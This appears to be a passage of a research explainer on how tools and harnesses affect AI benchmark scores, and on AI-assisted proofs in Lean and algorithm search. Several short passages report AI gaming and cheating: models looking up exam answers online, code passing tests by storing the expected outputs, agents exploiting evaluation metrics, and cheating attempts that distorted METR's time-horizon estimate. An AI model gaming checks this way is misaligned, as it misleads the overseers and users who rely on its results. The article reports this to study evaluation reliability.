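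These results are consistent with the compiler study because the tasks are so different. A tool can replace a larger model when it supplies what makes the larger model better. Tools can reduce compilation errors in this way, but they mostly can't supply the knowledge of which of ten functions causes a bug or, presumably, of what a program ought to do.

### Formal proofs with and without Lean's feedback

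A tool can have a much larger effect than this. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents prove theorems in Lean, using 341 problems from 24 advanced sources, mostly university courses. Mathematicians wrote the formal statement of each theorem, and the agent had to supply the proof, often including definitions and intermediate results missing from Mathlib, Lean's main library. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the most successful model, solved 281 problems. Its accepted solutions added a median of 319 lines of Lean.

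Two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, also attempted problems without tools. They received the statement, the local definitions and the informal proof, and had to write everything in one go. On the 230 problems with a single proof to fill in, Sol solved 6, compared with 163 as an agent with tools. Gemini solved 3, compared with 148.

This comparison has the same flaw as the compiler study, but more extreme. A typical successful agent run took more than a hundred turns, while the model without tools had one. So Arnal and colleagues also removed tools one at a time on a fixed set of 72 problems, keeping the agent loop and the limit of $200 per problem. Besides tools for reading and editing files, the full harness had a scratchpad that runs fragments of Lean, a build command that compiles the whole submission, and Loogle, a search engine for Mathlib.

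| Tools available | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, three runs | 38, 36, 38 | 43, 44, 43 |
| No scratchpad | 36 | 45 |
| No Loogle | 35 | 44 |
| No build command | 24 | 39 |
| No scratchpad or build command | 1 | 4 |
| Files only | 1 | 1 |

Without the scratchpad and the build command, the agents could no longer check whether Lean accepted what they wrote, and they solved almost no problems. They could still reread and rewrite their proofs until the budget ran out, so a shortage of attempts doesn't explain the drop. Arnal and colleagues ran each reduced version only once, and only with these two models, but the three full runs differed by at most two problems. The fall from 43 problems to 4 is far outside that range, while the rise from 44 to 45 is within it.

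Removing one tool at a time can be misleading, because agents can use other tools in its place. The scratchpad and the build command can each do much of what the other does, so the table's second row makes the scratchpad look useless, and the fourth makes the build command look moderately useful to Gemini and slightly useful to Sol. Sol used the scratchpad to reconstruct the missing build command on 26 of the 72 problems. When Loogle was removed, the agents searched Mathlib's files instead, and Sol's median number of file reads rose from about 7 per run to 55. An ablation can therefore show that an agent doesn't need what a tool provides only if it also removes the tool's substitutes.

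Feedback matters much more here than in the C experiment, probably in part because the proofs are longer. With an independent 99% chance of getting each line right, an agent would write a 300-line proof without an error only about 5% of the time, but an agent with feedback can find and repair the bad lines. The short C programs offered fewer chances to go wrong, and the better models got most of them to compile on the first attempt. Lean's check is also very close to what the experimenters wanted to measure, since they had already fixed the statement to be proved. All the feedback was computed on a computer, so in this case an agent needs a lot of checking from outside the model but no new measurements.

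The informal textbook proof mattered far less. Arnal and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Gemini all 341 problems with and without the textbook, apparently at a lower reasoning setting than in the main test. Opus 5 solved 204 problems with it and 200 without, while Gemini solved 136 with it and 133 without. Both models opened the book in more than 93% of the runs where they had it. The book helped on some problems. Opus 5 proved Rouché's theorem, a result about counting the zeros of complex functions, by following the book's argument, but without the book it gave up before the final step. On other problems, the book's proof was hard to express in Lean, and the model did better finding its own. Arnal and colleagues attribute the small overall difference to how much mathematics these models already know. A less famous body of work, or one written after the models were trained,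 might well give a different result.

Changing the harness also made little difference to Opus 5. It solved 211 problems with the standard agent loop and 218 with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness for programming. It solved 20 problems only with Claude Code and 13 only with the standard loop. On 18 of those 20, it pursued the same mathematical idea in both harnesses but stopped too early in the standard loop.

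The standard harness helped some other models a lot. It did not let an agent give up before using 10% of its budget. If those early surrenders had counted, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would have scored 141 instead of 180, and Gemini 138 instead of 179. The harness also summarised the conversation when it grew too long for the model's context, so that the model could keep working. DeepSeek solved 101 of its 180 problems after the first summary. Opus 5 gained nothing from the ban on early surrender and only 11 problems from the summaries, so the choice of harness may matter more for weaker models than it did for Opus 5.

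### Humanity's Last Exam

Tools have a smaller effect on questions that require knowledge as much as checking. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions, some with images, meant to be at the limits of expert knowledge. A few developers publish results on it for the same model with and without tools.

The notes page *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which collects developer-reported scores, lists 42.7% and 60.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. The weaker model gained 17.3 points with tools and the stronger one 7.9. That would fit Bellam's finding that tools add less when a model can already do the task without them, but this is weak evidence of a trend because it covers only two models, tested by two companies under different conditions, and DeepSeek's entry doesn't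 describe the tools.

We know more about the conditions for Mythos Preview. With tools, the model could search the web, open pages and run code, and it could work through as many as three million tokens while the harness condensed the context every 50,000. The 7.9 points are the combined effect of all this. Running the model with the same token allowance but no tools would show how much came from thinking for longer, and running it with only the web or only the code interpreter would separate the effect of looking things up from that of calculating.

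A model with web access may also find the exam's answers online. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam, had another model review every transcript for signs that the answer had come from such a source, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. Such checks can miss cases. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) lowered the with-tools score of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detection method found three more cases of cheating. The corrected score could still include cases that nobody detected.

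Other developers report only one of the two numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score as 57.2% with tools but has no score without them, so the gain from tools can't be calculated. The same table lists Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, at 65.0% with tools. We can't tell from these scores whether Astra knows less, searches less well or had different tools.

### One model, two harnesses

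GPT-6 Astra's score on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, varied widely with the harness used. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

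The difference is in what information each harness preserves. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

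The two headline figures come from different reasoning settings, but the better memory also helped greatly when the setting was the same. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% without it and 98.6% with it. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The model therefore did far better with the better memory and little reasoning than with a great deal of reasoning alone. The better result also cost less, at about $17,000 against $26,000 for the maximum setting, presumably because the model didn't have to keep working out what it had already understood.

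The games were the same in both harnesses, so the comparison shows that scores depend on both the model and the harness. The 62.7% doesn't mean that Astra was unable to learn the remaining games, and the 99.9% can't be attributed to the model alone. The comparison isn't a tool ablation, because neither harness gave the model a code interpreter, a search engine or any other source of outside information.

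The choice of harness also affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI lists Astra's score of 99.9% next to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI says that Astra ran on OpenAI's own harness but doesn't mention a similar arrangement for Claude. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair basis for comparing developers, and Astra scored 62.7% on it.

ARC Prize did let Astra use a code interpreter in a third setup, called PRO-LONG, where the model built its own software for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it observed. Running PRO-LONG with and without the interpreter would show how much the tool helps, but ARC Prize gives no score for this setup.

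## When do tools fail to help, or mislead?

A tool can lower a model's score even when it works as intended. Bellam's placebo tools were designed to be useless, but a correct calculation, a relevant web page or a passing test can also lead a model to a wrong answer.

### Settling for a formula that fits

In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 324 tasks that require working out a physical law by experiment. The tasks cover 12 areas of physics and take place in simulated worlds with altered versions of textbook laws. In one, gravity weakens with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2, so a model that recites Newton's law gets the task wrong.

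The model has up to ten rounds of experiments. In each round it chooses up to 20 sets of conditions, such as two masses and a distance, and the simulator returns the results. In the simplest tasks, the results are values of the quantity the law describes. In the others, the law is one part of a larger system, and the model has to infer the law from other quantities. The model then submits a formula, which counts as right if its form matches the hidden law, whatever the values of its constants. Every model did the tasks with and without a Python interpreter.

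The Python interpreter helped the weaker models. In the altered gravity world, doubling the distance from 4 to 8 divided the force by 2.83, which is 2^1.5. Without Python, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had these figures but didn't work out the exponent and submitted the familiar inverse-square law. With Python, it tried 71 exponents between 0.5 and 4 and found the right one.

Models that found at least 40% of the laws without a Python interpreter did slightly worse with one. GPT-5 fell from 75.9% to 73.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 65.4% to 63.7%. Zheng and colleagues think that stronger models need little help with arithmetic and instead use Python to fit a formula to their data, then stop looking for alternatives once it fits well enough.

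They looked for signs of this in the models' code and in how the models wrote about the problem. GPT-5-mini used 69% of its code for fitting functions and 17% for arithmetic, compared with 26% and 46% for GPT-4.1. They also counted exploratory phrases such as "what if" and confirming phrases such as "verify" in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning. The exploratory share was over 82% without code and under 77% when the model could run code even once. It barely changed in Qwen3-235B, a weaker model.

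Zheng and colleagues call this evidence suggestive rather than causal, and it fits some models better than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 45% less text per task when it had the interpreter, which is consistent with stopping early. But GPT-5 wrote only 4% less, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 2% more. The losses are also small. GPT-5 lost 2.6 points, and its score with code has a reported margin of ±2.4. On the hardest tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with code, scoring 22.2% against 16.7% without it.

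It is unclear whether newer models still have this problem, since GPT-5 dates from August 2025. In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) returned to the same benchmark more than a year later, but they tested only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and only on the simplest kind of system. They tried to prevent premature fitting by separating it from exploration. A program first varies one input at a time, and the model proposes up to five formulas. In most versions, the program then takes measurements where these formulas disagree. Finally, the model receives a fresh prompt and proposes a law based on the collected data, with no further experiments allowed.

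The table shows their results on medium-difficulty tasks, all obtained with an interpreter. The error is on a logarithmic scale, where 0.1 means predictions of large values are typically off by about 10%.

| Model and procedure | Right law | Mean prediction error | Measurements per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, free to experiment as it likes | 16.7% | 2.514 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, explore then commit | 40.3% | 0.202 | 8.6 |
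| GPT-4.1, free to experiment as it likes | 37.5% | 0.626 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4.1, explore then commit | 43.1% | 0.149 | 8.9 |

The separation may not have caused the improvement. The new procedure also gave the model automatic estimates of how the output depends on each input, which the free version lacked. Choosing measurements at random produced about as many correct laws as choosing them by disagreement.

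A formula can predict results well and still be the wrong law. Under the new procedure, 48 of GPT-4.1's 72 formulas had an error of 0.1 or less, but only 31 were right, so at least 17 had a low error but were wrong.

A tool can fail to help when the data don't distinguish between the candidate formulas. A force of 3*x* and a force of 3 sin *x* differ by less than 0.2% when *x* is between 0 and 0.1, but at *x* = 2 the first is 6 and the second about 2.7. A model that has only measured below 0.1 can fit either formula almost perfectly, and measurement error makes them even harder to tell apart. When Zheng and colleagues added noise to GPT-5-mini's measurements, even the smallest amount cut its accuracy by 12% to 16%, and the interpreter didn't prevent this loss. More noise lowered accuracy further, although the formulas' predictions remained about as good.

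A model may have the right formula among its candidates and still not choose it. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested agents on 118 problems from current research and found that they did not consistently pick the best of the laws they had proposed. Models can also disregard results that contradict their beliefs. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) cites an analysis in which agents revised a refuted belief in only 26% of cases.

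### Right answers turned wrong

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) tested models on 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science. Answering them requires interpreting evidence such as spectra, microscope images and X-ray diffraction patterns. Eleven models answered the questions both with and without tools. With tools, ten could search the web and run code, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon could only search.

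All eleven models scored higher with tools. Qwen3.8 Flash gained the most, 99 questions, rising from 36.6% to 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra gained the least, one question. The table gives the figures for the eight models whose counts of changed answers match their scores.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (search only) | 54.9% | 56.1% | 58 | 45 |
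| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 53.8% | 53 | 52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 54.5% | 64 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.7% | 52.7% | 113 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 47.0% | 95 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.4% | 48.1% | 80 | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.3% | 48.9% | 127 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38.6% | 43.5% | 132 | 77 |

Across all eleven models, 1,150 wrong answers became right and 681 right answers became wrong. A model often answers differently the second time, so many of these changes had nothing to do with tools. A language model, followed by human experts, examined the records and concluded that tools had played a substantial part in 708 of the corrections and 250 of the new errors, or almost three corrections for every error. The remaining 442 corrections and 431 errors nearly cancel out, as they would by chance.

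Astra doesn't fit this pattern. Tools contributed to 42 of its corrections and 20 of its errors. Its changes without a contribution from tools were 11 corrections and 32 errors, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The interface may have differed between the two runs, as Han and colleagues warn, or the tools may have done some harm that the examiners couldn't see in the records.

Han and colleagues sorted 706 of the corrections by how the tool had helped:

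| Use of the tool | Corrections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 340 | 48.2% |
| Analysing an image with code | 263 | 37.3% |
| Cross-checking information | 74 | 10.5% |
| Calculating with code | 29 | 4.1% |

Calculation mattered least, probably because these questions depend more on knowing the facts and reading the images accurately. Analysing an image with code, such as measuring tumours in stored scans, extracts more information from an existing measurement.

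They also sorted 247 of the new errors by type. In 47.8% of them, the model combined its evidence badly, for instance by relying on a search result over the experimental data in the question. In 25.1% it chose the wrong action, such as an unsuitable way of processing the image, and in 16.6% it misread or miscalculated something. In the remaining 10.5%, it kept calling tools endlessly or never produced an answer.

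Models also neglect evidence when they have no tools. When Han and colleagues removed the images from the questions, 28 models pointed out that evidence was missing and declined to answer in only 9.2% of cases. The prompt asked for an answer, and some questions contain clues in the text. But a model that will answer a question about a spectrum without seeing it may also give the spectrum too little weight when a web page contradicts it.

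### Tools with nothing useful in them

*ToolLibGen* (2025) compared several kinds of tool on multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and medicine. One version of each model reasoned in text and another had only a Python interpreter. Others could search a collection of functions that GPT-5 had written by extracting reusable steps from worked solutions. The loose collection for mathematics contained about 175,000 functions, many of them overlapping, and merging related ones produced an organised library of about 8,900. These are average scores on questions that GPT-5 had not used to write the functions:

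| Model | Text only | Python only | Loose collection | Organised library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.1% | 52.2% | 57.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 54.0% | 51.6% | 57.3% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.8% | 49.3% | 54.2% | 56.3% |

Python alone lowered the score of every model in every subject. GPT-4.1 lost the most in medicine, where it fell from 55.8% to 48.8%. Python gives large gains on arithmetic and competition mathematics, but it probably failed to help here because many of the questions require knowledge that an interpreter doesn't contain, such as which drug treats a condition.

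The loose collection contained plenty of knowledge but made almost no difference to GPT-4.1. The harness showed the model the five functions that best matched its search, but the collection had so many similar functions that these often looked relevant without being useful. For a question about an unfair die, searching the loose collection returned a related function that didn't help, while searching the organised library returned a general function for binomial probabilities, which helped.

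GPT-5 is stronger than the three models that used its functions, so some of the improvement comes from GPT-5's knowledge. The gains were even larger on the questions GPT-5 had used to build the library, but that comparison is unfair to text reasoning because the science and medical questions came from a pool that the researchers had selected because a model reasoning in text got them wrong.

A model may not use what a helpful tool returns. Among 50 of GPT-4.1's failures with the organised library, the most common problem was that the model followed its own beliefs and ignored helpful output. Han and colleagues' study found the opposite error to be most common, with models giving outside information too much weight.

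An unnecessary tool can also divert effort from more useful work. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes a process that automatically improves a programming agent's harness. The process raised a Claude Haiku model's success rate on C++ tasks from 11.1% to 22.2%. When the researchers installed a plausible tool for finding duplicated code before the process began, the rate fell to 9.3%. The tool worked as described, but the process spent its rounds integrating it instead of adding the working rules that had produced the gain. This is a single comparison.

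### Passing the check without being right

A program that compiles can still be wrong, and a formula that fits the data may not be the underlying law. These checks measure something that usually accompanies a right answer, but a model that searches for whatever passes may also find answers that pass for other reasons. For example, a program that is supposed to sort lists can pass three known tests by storing the three expected outputs.

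Such exploits matter most when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model's attempts pass a check only if they are correct or exploit a fault in the check. If 20% of attempts are correct and another 2% exploit the fault, about 91% of the accepted answers are correct. On a harder task where only 0.5% are correct and 2% still exploit the fault, only 20% of the accepted answers are correct. A passing result is therefore least trustworthy on the hardest problems, where people tend to want help most. Training a model against the check can make this worse, because it rewards exploits as much as correct answers.

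*Grounding SWE-Agent Decisions in Architecture-0 Design* (2026) found that programming agents built on older models such as GPT-4o tended to make up plausible text when they had no way to run code. When they had execution tools, their failures shifted towards exploiting the metric meant to evaluate them.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, faced the same problem in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. Someone who checked only whether the model had passed could have greatly overestimated its abilities.

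### When should a tool help?

Let *a* be a model's accuracy without a tool, *c* the chance that the tool corrects a wrong answer, and *d* the chance that it spoils a right one. The tool changes the model's accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ad*,

so it helps if *c*/*d* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). A model that is right half the time benefits from any tool that corrects at a higher rate than it spoils. A model that is right 90% of the time needs a tool whose correction rate is more than nine times its spoiling rate.

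Tools add less to stronger models largely because stronger models have fewer wrong answers to correct. In Han and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected 19.3% of its wrong answers when it had tools, but changed 17.9% of its right answers to wrong ones. For Astra, the figures were 10.3% and 8.7%. The ratio of the first rate to the second is slightly better for Astra, but Flash had more wrong answers to correct, so it gained 55 questions overall while Astra gained only one. Some answers would change on any second run, so these rates overstate both how often tools help and how often they harm.

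The correction rate should be high when the tool supplies something the task requires and the model lacks, such as exact arithmetic, a missing fact or a verdict on a proof. Giving the model another chance to think is usually not enough. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), models kept a working program from an earlier step of a long problem but could no longer run it, and up to three chances to revise their answers helped little. When they could run code, a model with 30 billion parameters often needed only one call, while a model with 4 billion needed several rounds of running and revising.

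The spoiling rate should be low when the model can judge whether a result is relevant, how much weight to give it and when to stop. These judgments depend more on the model than on the tool, and a better search engine won't help a model that discards the data it is supposed to interpret whenever a web page contradicts them. When a task requires exploration, the model also has to keep looking for alternatives after it finds a formula that fits.

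A tool used as a check should measure something very close to the actual goal, and the model should be able to influence the result only by doing the task. Lean comes close to meeting both requirements once somebody has stated the theorem correctly. A test suite is a better check if the model can't see or alter the tests. A formula's fit to a set of measurements is a weaker check, because it covers only the conditions in which the measurements were taken.

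## Which discoveries can be made with a computer alone?

An agent can do an entire research project on a computer if the object of study is digital or if a program can completely check a proposed answer. Such a check is possible in mathematics, and in algorithm design a program can often score each candidate. Machine learning researchers study trained models, which are digital, by running them.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

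A Lean file contains statements and proofs, and here is a very short one:

```lean
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The part between the colon and `:=` is the statement. The proof is `rfl`, which is short for reflexivity and works when both sides compute to the same value. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, Lean rejects the file.

A small program called the kernel checks proofs in Lean. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Subramanian, 2026), describes this as a trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. It doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable model wrote the proof. The kernel itself could have a bug, and Lean has had some. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

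Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from what a mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. In this version, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, because Lean's rules allow false statements, but an attempt to prove it would fail. A statement that is accidentally easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous, because the proof may succeed.

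An expert would notice the zero at once, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in the theorem's statement. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it.

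Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new, so it would accept a correct formal version of a solution that had already been published. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, hadn't known of those solutions.

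A formal proof is not necessarily a discovery. In 2026, Anthropic's agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles had already proved in the 1990s. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to write a Lean proof by hand, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the agents' proof, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

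### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers thin out at a rate that a simple formula estimates well. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the errors in that estimate to the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs for which it returns 0) determine how large the errors are. Riemann's hypothesis is that every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from a trivial series at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed the Riemann hypothesis by computer for trillions of zeros of the zeta function in a 2021 paper, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports. Their calculation couldn't prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and a single exception would refute it. A proof covers all of them in a finite number of steps, which a computer can check.

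On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note in place of a conventional paper. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its Mathlib library certified both the statement and the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains what they checked:

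- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This rules out the simplest way to cheat, which is to assume what one is supposed to prove.

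The verification is probably as good as it can be for a proof that nobody has read in full. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, still listed this one as unsolved on 22 November. That is little evidence against the proof, because Clay's rules require two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians.

According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then supplied key steps that he does not yet fully understand. Because they worked together, the case is weak evidence about what a model can do by itself. But neither of them had to measure anything, so it is strong evidence that some discoveries don't require experiments.

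### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, that an internal system had proved that it can. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

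This proof assumes an outside force pushing the fluid, as Clay's statement of the problem allows. Three days later, Clay said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its own review.

OpenAI published a 166-page paper along with the Lean code, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the two differ, so the code does not verify the paper as written. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the size of a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it uses a different argument that needs five. Another estimate differs in both its statement and its proof.

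A simpler example in the same paper shows how this can happen. Bastounis and colleagues wrote a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which setting *x* to 0 shows is wrong. They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this proof into Lean. The model found the right factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and returned a correct proof. Lean accepted it, so the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong.

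Bastounis and colleagues do not say OpenAI's paper contains an error. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The theorem therefore has strong support, but the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other long and difficult manuscript.

That scrutiny matters because mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true as well as whether it is. James Maynard of Oxford said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Somebody may still rewrite the proof in a form that people can learn from, but until then its main value is in confirming that the theorem is true.

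A stronger result is still in doubt. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that the fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. One step depends on a file of numerical data that they had not yet released, so other mathematicians could not fully check it.

### How often do models succeed?

We can't tell from famous successes how many problems a model tried and failed to solve. So Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models the same 68 problems under the same conditions. Bloom chose the problems for interest and difficulty from 652 problems on his website that were open in August 2026. To solve one, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without human guidance, on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

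A low score on the Erdős test is compatible with a steady supply of new theorems like those OpenAI has announced, because the problems were selected differently. In August, OpenAI published ten results on major open problems. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens in total, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is about $200 per problem, less than the budget in the Erdős test. The ten results were the successes among a larger number of major problems that OpenAI had tried. Bloom picked problems for their difficulty, after models had spent several months solving the easier ones.

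OpenAI disclosed more about failures in October, when it released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. It had posed about 4,000 problems and grouped the results into 372 families, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That is about one family for every eleven problems. The actual success rate could be higher or lower, since some results only make progress on a problem and OpenAI chose which ones were significant enough to publish.

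About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. By Xena's count, 290 theorems have code, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. For the other 250 or so, the code may establish the main result. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically put these through the kind of checks that the Riemann proof passed, though the post's author saw no reason to expect failures.

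For the papers without code, readers have only the model's written argument and whatever checking OpenAI did. The company withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error that broke one paper's argument and a construction the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports. Lean would probably have caught the sign error. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

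OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland advises people to treat such claims as unverified until they can run the model themselves. A theorem with a sound Lean proof is true however the model found it, but outsiders can't yet tell how much help the model had or how easily it could do the same again.

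### Searching for better algorithms

Designing an algorithm often means improving a score rather than proving a theorem. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, does this by varying and selecting programs. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version of it. The system then repeats four steps:

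1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts and puts it into a prompt, along with other good attempts and their scores.
2. A language model proposes changes to the parent.
3. The harness runs the changed program and scores it.
4. If the result is promising, the program goes into the database, which keeps a variety of approaches so that the search doesn't settle on one too early.

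A search that keeps partial improvements is far more efficient than one that samples complete answers and checks each one. Suppose a better program needs ten changes, and the model has a 1% chance of proposing the next one on any attempt. The chance of getting all ten right at once is 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion. If each change raises the score by itself, the system can keep it and look for the next, and it will find all ten in about 1,000 attempts. The method works much less well if the score rises only after all ten changes are in place.

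AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a scheme that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method can be used at two levels by treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are themselves 2 × 2 matrices, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found its scheme by improving a program that searches for such schemes. Anyone can verify the scheme by expanding the 48 products and comparing the result with the 16 entries of the true product.

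Critics soon pointed out that mathematicians had reached 48 long before. Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968 that takes 48 multiplications for this size, and Abraham Waksman got down to 46 in 1970. Winograd's method uses the identity

*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) − *x*₁*x*₂ − *y*₁*y*₂.

The left side takes two multiplications and the right side three, but *x*₁*x*₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and *y*₁*y*₂ only on a column of the second, so one can calculate each product once and reuse it.

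The identity holds only if the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Expanding the right side gives *y*₂*x*₂ where the left side has *x*₂*y*₂, and these are equal for numbers but generally not for matrices. Winograd's and Waksman's methods therefore can't treat blocks of a large matrix as single entries, while Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's scheme can. When AlphaEvolve's scheme is applied recursively to *n* × *n* matrices, the number of multiplications grows roughly as *n*^2.792, compared with *n*^2.807 for Strassen's.

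So the discovery was real but narrower than "the fewest multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices" suggests. In 2022, DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had found a scheme with 47 multiplications that works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. A few weeks after AlphaEvolve's announcement, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) published a scheme with 48 that needs no complex numbers. Some theoretical methods have better growth rates than any of these, but they are faster only for matrices too large to use in practice.

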